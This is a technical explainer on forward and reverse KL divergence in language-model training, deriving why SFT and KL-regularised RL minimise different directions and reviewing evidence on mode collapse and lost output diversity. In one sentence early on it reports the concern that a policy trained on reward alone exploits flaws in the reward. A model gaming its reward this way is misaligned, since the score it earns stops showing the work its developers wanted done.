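# Reverse KL divergence in training language models: why it is hard to minimise and what its mode-seeking does

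## The two directions of KL divergence, and which one SFT and RL minimise

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike a distance, it usually changes when the two distributions are swapped.

The asymmetry matters for large language models because the two main methods of training them after pre-training minimise KL divergence in different directions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses, which minimises forward KL. Reinforcement learning (RL) samples responses from the model, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score well. Its standard form, which includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, minimises reverse KL. Researchers have used this difference to explain why models give less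 varied answers after RL, and why they seem to forget less than after SFT. How much it can explain depends on exactly what each method minimises.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

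$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\;\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\;\cdots\;\pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the model being trained, which RL researchers call the *policy*. For a given prompt, the policy is a probability distribution over all possible responses. Training averages over many prompts, but the mathematics is the same for each, so the formulas below fix one prompt and omit $x$.

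With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute an average over responses by listing them all. However, it is easy to draw a sample from the policy and to compute the probability that the policy gives to a particular response.

### Forward and reverse KL

Let $p$ be the *target distribution*, the distribution that training would produce if it worked perfectly. Forward KL puts the target first:

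$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log p(y) - \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Reverse KL puts the policy first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y) - \log p(y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}$ means the average over responses sampled from $p$, and $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means the average over responses sampled from $\pi$. To estimate forward KL, we therefore need responses from the target, such as answers written by experts, whereas to estimate reverse KL, we sample responses from the policy.

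The choice of samples also determines which errors each divergence penalises most. Forward KL is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the target can produce, and reverse KL is infinite if the policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the target. Textbooks therefore call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability, such as one way of solving a problem.

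Both divergences reach zero only when the policy equals the target. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on a method for fine-tuning language models, states that the two directions have the same minimiser if the model can represent the target exactly, but may have different ones if it cannot. The direction can therefore affect the final result only when the model cannot match the target or when training stops short of the optimum.

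### SFT minimises forward KL

In SFT the target is whatever process produced the example responses, whether human annotators or a stronger model. Splitting the forward KL formula into its two terms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log p(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log \pi(y)\big]$$

The first term is minus the entropy of the target, written $H(p)$, which measures how varied the target's responses are. The second term, with its minus sign, is the *cross-entropy* between target and policy. So

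$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) = \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log \pi(y)\big]}_{\text{cross-entropy}} \;-\; \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{constant}}$$

No change to the policy can alter $H(p)$. Minimising the cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimising forward KL, and both have the same gradient. Given $N$ example responses, the trainer estimates the cross-entropy as

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_i)$$

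which is the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after pre-training, derives it in the same way. Pre-training uses the same loss on a much larger body of text, so it minimises forward KL too.

The target's probabilities $p(y)$ don't appear in this loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) observes that training generative models in general requires samples of the data but never the data's probabilities. This helps because nobody knows how likely a given annotator was to write one particular 300-word answer. A small drawback is that $H(p)$ is also unknown, so the trainer can tell from the loss whether the policy is getting closer to the target, but not how far away it still is.

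### KL-regularised RL minimises reverse KL

RL starts from a *reward*, a number $r(y)$ for each response. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers now often use *verifiable rewards* instead. A program checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer with the known solution or running the code against tests, and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

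Maximising reward alone can damage a model. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list the usual worries: the language degrades, the policy exploits flaws in the reward, and the model loses earlier abilities. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for leaving the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the model, usually from the start of training. The objective to maximise is then

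$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the regularisation strength $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Nothing in this formula looks like matching a target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that it is one all the same, and the proof takes only a few lines. First write out the penalty, so that everything sits inside one average over the policy's samples:

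$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) - \beta \log \pi(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can join the reference probability inside a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big) - \log \pi(y)\Big]$$

The product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing by its sum $Z$ makes it one:

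$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting $Z \, p^*(y)$ in place of the product brings out a constant:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p^*(y) - \log \pi(y)\big] + \beta \log Z$$

The average that remains is minus the reverse KL from the policy to $p^*$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*) + \beta \log Z$$

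Because $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy, maximising $J$ is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$. The *tilted target* $p^*$ is the reference model's distribution, reweighted to give more probability to responses with high reward.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, one wrong and two correct, and $\beta = 0.5$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | Target probability |
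|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| B (correct) | 0.3 | 1 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| C (correct) | 0.1 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

Dividing the products by their sum, $Z = 3.56$, gives the last column. The chance of a correct response rises from 0.4 to 0.83. The wrong response keeps some probability. B remains three times as likely as C because they have the same reward, so the tilt multiplies both by the same factor.

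The derivation also shows exactly how much the objective can still improve. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) writes this amount as $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$, which equals the best possible value of the objective, $\beta \log Z$, minus its current value. In the example, the best possible value is 0.63. The untrained reference model scores 0.40, since its average reward is 0.4 and it incurs no penalty. A policy that always gave the same correct answer, B, would get the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.60, so it would also score 0.40.

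That result depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 5$ the target is about 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, barely different from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$ the wrong answer has a probability below one in ten thousand. With no penalty, the tilted target is undefined because its formula would divide by zero. As Korbak and colleagues point out, pure reward maximisation only requires that all the probability go to the responses with the highest reward. In the example, any split between B and C would do equally well, including B alone. Lambert reports that many RL programs for reasoning models switch off the KL penalty, and for those "RL minimises reverse KL" no longer follows from the derivation.

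### Two divergences with the same name

In RL, "reverse KL" can refer to the penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, or to the divergence to the tilted target, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*)$. The penalty is one term of the objective, whereas maximising the whole objective is equivalent to minimising the divergence to the target. Both are reverse KLs because they average over the policy's samples. Lambert uses the name for both in different parts of the same chapter, and Shah and colleagues use it for the penalty. Korbak and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two.

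The penalty and the divergence to the target move in opposite directions during training. In the example, the policy starts as the reference model, so the penalty is 0 and the divergence to the target is 0.47. If training succeeds perfectly, the divergence to the target falls to 0 and the penalty rises to 0.39. A plot of "reverse KL" that climbs steadily during training is showing the penalty, and the rise is not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

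The distinction also matters for arguments about diversity. Someone who blames reverse KL for a loss of variety may mean that the penalty is too weak to hold the policy near the reference model, or that the divergence to the target lets the policy ignore part of the target. These problems have different remedies, so it is clearer to use "reverse KL" only for the divergence to the target and to call the divergence to the reference model the KL penalty.

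### Why each method uses its direction

In SFT, the trainer has samples from the target distribution but does not know the target's probabilities, whereas in RL the trainer can score any response but has no samples from the target.

For SFT, Kotha (2025), in *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL*, shows how few options there are. The argument concerns *f-divergences*, a large family of measures that includes both directions of KL. Each member has the form

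$$D_f(p \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, f(t), \qquad t = \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

for some convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives forward KL, and $f(t) = -\log t$ gives reverse KL, as a table in *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) sets out.

To train a model on such a divergence, one needs its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The product rule and the chain rule give

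$$\nabla D_f = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y)\,\big[f(t) - t f'(t)\big]$$

Now $\nabla \pi(y) = \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)$, and $\pi(y) = p(y)/t$. Substituting both turns the sum into an average over samples from the target:

$$\nabla D_f = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\left(\frac{f(t)}{t} - f'(t)\right)\nabla \log \pi(y)\right]$$

The trainer has the samples $y$ and can compute $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ for each, but the factor in round brackets depends on $t$ and hence on the unknown $p(y)$. This dependence disappears if the factor is a constant $c$. Kotha uses an online solver for the resulting equation, but it is easy to solve by hand. If we write $f(t) = t\,g(t)$, the condition becomes $-t\,g'(t) = c$, so $g(t) = -c \log t$ plus a constant, which must be zero because $f(1) = 0$. Therefore $f(t) = -c\,t \log t$, which is forward KL up to scale. For reverse KL the factor is $(1 - \log t)/t$, which the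 trainer can't evaluate without knowing $p(y)$.

Forward KL is thus the only f-divergence whose gradient can be estimated in this way from target samples alone. As Kotha notes, the result does not cover measures outside this family, such as mean squared error. It also assumes that the trainer has no other information about the target. With a second model to estimate the ratio $t$, the trainer could use other f-divergences, but the estimate would introduce errors.

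In RL the situation is reversed. Taking the logarithm of the tilted target gives

$$\log p^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

The first two terms are easy to compute for any response. The third can't be computed in practice, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. But in reverse KL, $\log Z$ is an additive constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

Here too there is a uniqueness theorem, from the study of sampling algorithms. It concerns gradient flows, which are continuous versions of gradient descent that move a whole probability distribution towards a target. *Sampling via Gradient Flows in the Space of Probability Measures* (2023) proves that, among f-divergences, only reverse KL changes by a fixed amount when the target is multiplied by a constant. Crucinio (2025), in *A note on the unique properties of the Kullback-Leibler divergence for sampling*,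 extends the result to Bregman divergences, another large family, which includes squared error. The gradient flow of any other member of either family requires the target's normalising constant. Reverse KL is therefore the natural choice when the target is known only up to a constant, though Crucinio notes that the kernel Stein discrepancy, which is outside both families, doesn't need the normalising constant either.

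RL starts without samples from its target, but one can produce them by sampling from the reference model and discarding some of the results. In the three-response example, keeping every correct response and a random 13.5% of the wrong ones yields exactly the tilted target. Discarding all the wrong ones yields probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, the limit of the tilted target as $\beta$ goes to zero. This second procedure, followed by SFT on the remaining responses, is a common training method called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Kotha observes that it minimises forward KL to a reward-weighted target of the same kind that RL approaches through reverse KL. SFT and RL can therefore share a target while minimising opposite directions of KL, so one can separate the effect of the direction from the effect of the target. The obstacle is compute, and the amount needed depends on the problem. If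 the reference model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts, each usable example takes about 10,000 samples.

### REINFORCE, GRPO and pass@k

The derivation describes an objective, and an algorithm still has to optimise it. The simplest is REINFORCE, which samples responses from the policy and follows the gradient estimate

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(r(y_i) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$$

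The number $b$ is a baseline, often the average reward. Responses that score above it become more likely and the others less likely. To include the KL penalty, the trainer subtracts $\beta \log\big(\pi(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)\big)$ from each reward. The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy.

The Chinese company DeepSeek later introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and used it to train its reasoning model R1. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of four is correct, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the rewards from that prompt don't contribute to the update. GRPO also limits how far a single batch of samples can move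 the policy.

GRPO adds its estimate of the KL penalty directly to the training loss instead of to the reward. Shah and colleagues show that the resulting gradient is biased, so GRPO does not optimise quite the same objective that the derivation starts from. They trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Using the correct gradient gave better results both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task.

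Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where GRPO ends up instead. They looked for policies that further training would leave unchanged, and ignored the limit on step size. At such a policy GRPO's penalty has the same gradient as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the reference model first. (They call this the "reverse" divergence, which is the opposite of the usage here.) The final policy is then

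$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - a(y)/\beta}$$

where $a(y)$ is the amount by which the response's normalised score exceeds the policy's average. This is still the reference model reweighted towards high reward, but the weights are not exponential. With the numbers of the three-response example and large groups, their formula gives correct responses a total probability of about 0.93, against 0.83 under the tilted target. For GRPO, then, "RL minimises reverse KL to the tilted target" is an approximation, and with these numbers the true end point is more concentrated on correct answers than the approximation suggests.

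Researchers usually measure the results of such training with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability $q$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-q)^k$. The reference model in the example has $q = 0.4$, so its chance of success is 40% with one attempt and 87% with four.

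## The view that reverse KL itself makes a model drop modes

Models usually give less varied answers after RL, and the most common explanation is that training uses reverse KL rather than forward KL. Reverse KL stays small when a policy gives almost no probability to part of its target, so reducing it can produce a policy that fits a few modes well and drops the others. Forward KL becomes very large in the same situation.

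### The cost of a missed mode

Both divergences are sums over responses. In forward KL, a response $y$ adds $p(y)\log\big(p(y)/\pi(y)\big)$. If the target gives $y$ a probability of 0.2, this term is 1.06 when the policy gives it 0.001, 2.44 at one in a million, and 3.82 at one in a billion. The term grows without limit as the policy's probability approaches zero.

In reverse KL, the same response adds $\pi(y)\log\big(\pi(y)/p(y)\big)$. The factor $\pi(y)$ shrinks faster than the logarithm grows in magnitude, so the term is only −0.005 when the policy gives the response a probability of 0.001, and zero when the policy never produces it.

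Reverse KL therefore has no direct charge for a missing response, but it does have an indirect one. Probabilities sum to one, so whatever the policy takes from one mode must go to another. Suppose the policy drops some modes and keeps the others in the right proportions, and let $m$ be the total probability of the kept modes under the target. On every response that the policy can produce, $\pi(y) = p(y)/m$, so

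$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \log\frac{1}{m}$$

Dropping a mode with 1% of the target's probability adds 0.01 to the reverse KL, dropping one with 10% adds 0.11, and dropping half the target adds 0.69. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) gives the corresponding result for approximations that need not sum to one. Excluding a region then increases the divergence by exactly that region's probability under the target. The best fit therefore keeps the regions with the most total probability, which are not always those with the highest peak.

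The RL objective multiplies this penalty by $\beta$. In the three-response example from the previous section, with $\beta = 0.5$, a policy that never gives the correct answer C but keeps A and B in the target's proportions scores 0.52. The reference model scores 0.40 and the best possible policy scores 0.63. Training can therefore gain about half of the available improvement while losing one of the two correct answers. The forward KL from the target to that policy is infinite.

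### One Gaussian fitted to two

The textbook illustration uses numbers on a line instead of responses. The target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, $N(-3, 1)$ and $N(3, 1)$. The policy has to be a single Gaussian, so it cannot match the target. It can either spread over both modes or concentrate on one.

| Fit | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, N(0, 10) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| One mode, N(3, 1) | 8.31 | 0.69 |

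Forward KL is far lower for the broad fit, which is the best Gaussian under forward KL because it has the same mean and variance as the target. Reverse KL is lower for the one-mode fit. It would be equally low for $N(-3, 1)$, so which mode the model keeps can depend on where training starts.

The forward KL of 8.31 comes almost entirely from the missed mode. Half of the target's samples lie there, and $\log(p/\pi)$ averages 17.3 over them. The reverse KL is 0.69, or $\log 2$, because the one-mode fit has twice the target's density at nearly all of its own samples. If the two centres move to −10 and 10, the forward KL of the one-mode fit rises to 99 and its reverse KL stays at 0.69.

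The broad fit is also flawed, because it puts 25% of its samples between −1 and 1, where the target has only 2%. For a language model, the equivalent is producing text that the target would hardly ever produce. Aboulalaâ (2026) gives an example of how this adds up in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. If implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one, and every later token is then conditioned on it. This is one reason developers usually exclude the least likely tokens when sampling.

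The example also depends on the gap between the modes. Minka explains that the fit avoids the second mode because covering it would mean putting probability in the valley between them, where the target has almost none. With the centres at −2 and 2, the valley is shallower, and a broad fit with a variance of 4.2 has a reverse KL of 0.23, against 0.63 for $N(2, 1)$, so reverse KL also favours the broad fit. Reverse KL therefore tends to seek a single mode when the modes are far enough apart. Two ways of proving a theorem are probably far enough apart, since a response that switches between them at random is nearly always wrong, but two wordings of the same sentence may not be.

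### From variational inference to language models

The argument comes from variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with a simpler one. Mean-field methods treat the variables as independent. They minimise reverse KL because averages over the simpler distribution are easy to compute. Minka called such divergences "zero-forcing" because they force the approximation to be zero wherever the target is zero.

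One of Minka's examples is closer to language than the Gaussians are. A variable $x$ is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and $y$ always equals $x$. The approximation must choose $x$ and $y$ independently. The forward-KL optimum gets each variable's probabilities right but produces a mismatched pair 3/8 of the time. The reverse-KL optimum always produces (1, 1), because any independent choice that sometimes produced (0, 0) would also sometimes produce a mismatch, which has zero probability under the target. Minka concluded that neither approximation is inherently better and that the choice depends on which properties of the target one needs to preserve.

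By 2023 researchers were using the same argument to explain why language models' outputs become less diverse after RL from human feedback (RLHF). *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) cited four earlier papers that had found this loss of diversity, and gave the switch from supervised learning to RL with reverse KL as a plausible cause. It illustrated the argument with a figure showing one curve fitted to two peaks. However, the reverse KL it discussed was the KL penalty, not the divergence to the tilted target. The algebra of a dropped mode is the same for both. Dropping outputs that hold half of the reference model's probability adds only $\log 2$ to the penalty, so the penalty does little to protect the reference model's variety.

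Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply the argument to the model's divergence from the target. They cite Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, among others, for the claim that reverse KL is mode-seeking. For a task with a verifier, the ideal target is the reference model's distribution with every wrong answer removed, and the tilted target approaches it as $\beta$ goes to zero. If RL uses a target this close to the ideal and the model still loses correct answers, they argue, the cause must be the divergence and not the target. There is a separate dispute about whether the target is really so harmless.

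### What the measurements show

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurement in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, starting with SFT on human-written summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and ran RL from the SFT model, using PPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.05.

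To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and scored each set on how many distinct word sequences it contained, how much the summaries differed in meaning, and how many contradictions there were between them. The RLHF model was much less diverse than the SFT model on the first two scores, but there was no meaningful difference on the third.

They repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older family of models. For the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, the word-sequence score fell from 0.79 after SFT to 0.07 after RLHF. The meaning score, which is one minus the average similarity between summaries, fell from 0.45 to 0.06. When they compared summaries of different posts instead, the gap between SFT and RLHF at this size disappeared.

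These results show that diversity fell but give little evidence of why. SFT and RLHF differed in data, target and sampling as well as in the direction of KL, and Kirk and colleagues offered no theoretical explanation. The drop is also larger than the Gaussian example would predict. In that example, the fit loses one mode but keeps the full width of the other, whereas the OPT model's scores of 0.07 and 0.06 mean that it wrote nearly the same summary 16 times.

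Kirk and colleagues also tried several weights for the KL penalty and found that larger ones reduced diversity, and generally performance too. This is hard to explain if training reaches its optimum, because a larger penalty moves the tilted target closer to the SFT model and so should make the policy more diverse.

The loss of diversity does not appear everywhere. The same researchers saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF models on instruction following, although they suspected their scores were unsuited to long answers. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF reduced diversity in most of the settings tested. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training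 affect the two differently.

The most serious complication comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), which studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RL. DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and in theory has the same optimum as KL-regularised RL. A third version, RL-Zero, went straight from pre-training to RL. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pre-trained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

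| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest losses of diversity came from SFT, which minimises forward KL. This is consistent with the mathematics, because a mass-covering divergence only spreads the policy over the target distribution. Think's SFT data came from just two teacher models, and a policy that faithfully imitates two similar teachers will be narrow. We therefore can't tell from a loss of diversity alone which direction of KL was minimised.

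The figure for RL-Zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Olmo 3's RL had no KL penalty, so it did not minimise reverse KL to a tilted target. RL-Zero also improved less than Think. It answered 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, while Think answered 93%. RL did sometimes narrow a model sharply. On the same problems, Instruct's RL stage removed 37% of the original diversity.

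A cleaner comparison would keep the target fixed and change only the direction of the KL. Kotha's *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* describes something close to this. In some early pre-training experiments, Kotha and a colleague minimised reverse KL instead of forward KL by mistake, and the models quickly collapsed. Compared with normally trained models, they had lower reverse KL and higher forward KL, and the texts they generated were much more similar to one another. This is the most direct evidence for the view in this section, because no reward had narrowed the target. Kotha also saw RL collapse to a mode when its target was the same as in ordinary pre-training. The post gives no numbers or model details for either observation, so both are suggestive at best.

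### When the argument applies

The argument holds only under one of the two conditions from the previous section: the policy cannot represent the target, or training stops before reaching it. Its proponents accept this. Kotha limits the claim to cases with "struggles in optimization or capacity", and Wang and colleagues expect the choice of divergence to matter most when the model is under-specified.

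One objection is that a language model, unlike a single Gaussian, has billions of parameters and chooses each token based on the earlier ones. In Minka's example of two variables that must match, the difficulty disappears once the second choice can depend on the first. A policy can likewise start half of its proofs with "Suppose not" and the other half with "By induction", then continue each one consistently, so it does not have to put any probability on incoherent mixtures of the two.

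A partial reply is that no model represents its target exactly. Aboulalaâ makes this point about pre-training, where the true distribution of language lies outside the family of distributions that the network can express. In RL the mismatch should be smaller, because the target is a reweighted copy of a model with the same architecture. But even the reweighting is demanding. After an unfinished response $s$, the tilted target gives the next token $v$ the probability

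$$p^*(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid s, v\big]$$

where the average is over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response. To match this exactly, the policy would need to know, at every token, how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. On hard problems it can only guess.

Small errors of this kind can matter a great deal under reverse KL. Divide the possible responses into groups, such as different methods of solving a problem. Let $m_i$ be the target's probability for group $i$, $w_i$ the policy's probability for it, and $k_i$ the reverse KL within the group. Then

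$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{m_i} + \sum_i w_i k_i$$

If the policy can't reduce the errors $k_i$ but can choose how often to use each method, the best choice is

$$w_i \;\propto\; m_i\, e^{-k_i}$$

Suppose two methods have equal probability under the target. The policy reproduces one perfectly and the other with an error of 0.01 per token, which adds up to 3 over 300 tokens. Under reverse KL, the second method's best share then falls from 50% to about 5%. Under forward KL, the corresponding formula weights the errors by $m_i$, which the policy can't change, so the best share stays at 50% however badly the policy imitates the method. This is probably the strongest argument for the view, because it needs no crude restriction on the policy. It does assume that one method is harder to imitate than the other and that the policy can't remove the error.

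The other reply is that real training stops early, usually when the reward levels off or the compute runs out. The three-response example shows how this could reduce diversity even when the policy can represent the target perfectly. With $\beta = 0.1$, almost all of the target's probability is on the correct answers, and B is still three times as likely as C. The policy has one adjustable score per response, starts at the reference model, and is trained separately with the exact gradient of each divergence. When 95% of responses are correct, B is about eight times as likely as C under reverse KL, but only slightly more than three times as likely under forward KL.

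Both directions begin by raising B faster than C. Under forward KL, the push on C depends only on how far C is below its target probability, so C soon catches up. Under reverse KL, the push is also multiplied by C's current probability, which is small. The ratio eventually returns to three, but this takes several times as long as reaching 95%. If training stopped at 95%, the policy would have become accurate and less diverse, even though the target was correct and the model had enough capacity to match it.

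Kruszewski and colleagues recognise that reverse KL could reduce diversity by having a different optimum "within a restricted parametric family" or by taking a different path through training, and they do not claim to know which one matters. They suggest starting training near forward KL and moving gradually towards reverse KL. If the final model keeps more diversity than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the path matters, but if the two models end up the same, the optimum matters. They left the experiment for future work.

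## The view that the training target is already narrow

A policy that minimised reverse KL perfectly would match its target, so it would lack variety only if the target did. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target usually does lack variety. With common training settings, the tilted target puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response, so even perfect optimisation would produce a narrow policy. They accept that reverse KL drops modes when the policy is a single Gaussian. But a policy with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome can reproduce several modes under either direction of KL, and they think language models are closer to this case.

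### Reward as evidence

An earlier form of the view concerned RL without a KL penalty, which pushes the policy towards the best response, or the few that tie for best. Korbak and colleagues called this *distribution collapse*. They argued that better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent it, because any probability on a slightly worse response lowers the average reward. Researchers had already seen samples become repetitive and less fluent in translation, summarisation, story generation and code generation.

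Korbak and colleagues argued that adding the KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, which multiplies a prior distribution by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to get a posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the tilted target is the posterior. The reward changes the reference model's distribution but doesn't replace it, and they gave this as the reason RL with a KL penalty keeps a model fluent and diverse.

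Korbak and colleagues also separated the choice of a target from the attempt to approximate it, since either can go wrong. Blaming reverse KL for lost modes puts the fault in the approximation, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues put it in the target, using the same formula that Korbak and colleagues had used to defend that target.

### The ratio between two responses

Under the tilted target, a response has log-probability $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta - \log Z$. Subtracting this expression for one response from the same expression for another removes the unknown $Z$:

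$$\log\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)} = \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

This is Bayes' rule in log-odds form, with the evidence as the first term and the prior odds as the second. It gives the exact ratio between the probabilities of any two responses under a perfectly trained policy, using only numbers the trainer can compute.

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, the log-ratio of their probabilities under the training target is 100, so the better response is about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. In Bayesian terms, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.001 is like counting the same evidence 100 times. Korbak and colleagues conceded that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing training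 settings, which include $\beta$.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) has a formal result that seems to contradict this. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, so does the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, and the paper concludes that the model cannot collapse. The premise is correct, but a response with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ will never be sampled in practice.

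The figure of $10^{43}$ depends heavily on the settings. With the penalty weight $\beta = 0.05$ that Kirk and colleagues used for summarisation, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response only 7.4 times as likely, while a gap of 1 makes it about 500 million times as likely. Only the reward gap divided by $\beta$ matters, so $\beta$ alone is a poor guide to how narrow a target is. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so the problem is worse for RL from human feedback than for RL with verifiable rewards.

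A mode also contains many responses, and its total probability under the target is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{mode}) \times \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid \text{mode}\big]$$

where the average is over the reference model's responses within that mode. When $\beta$ is small, a few top-scoring responses dominate this average. Two methods of solving a problem may have the same average reward, yet the target can strongly favour whichever has the highest-scoring individual response.

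When one response has the higher reward and the other has the higher reference probability, $\beta$ determines which of them the target favours. They are equally likely when

$$\beta = \frac{r(y_2) - r(y_1)}{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a policy with 100 possible outcomes. One mode had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the preferred mode should switch at $\beta = 0.25/1.90$, or about 0.132. In their simulations, the trained policy switched from preferring the first mode to preferring the second between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$.

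Only a narrow range of $\beta$ keeps both modes. With these numbers, neither mode is more than twice as likely as the other when $\beta$ is between about 0.10 and 0.21. At $\beta = 0.01$ the second mode is ten billion times as likely as the first. Raising $\beta$ is only a partial solution, because it also leaves more probability on poor responses.

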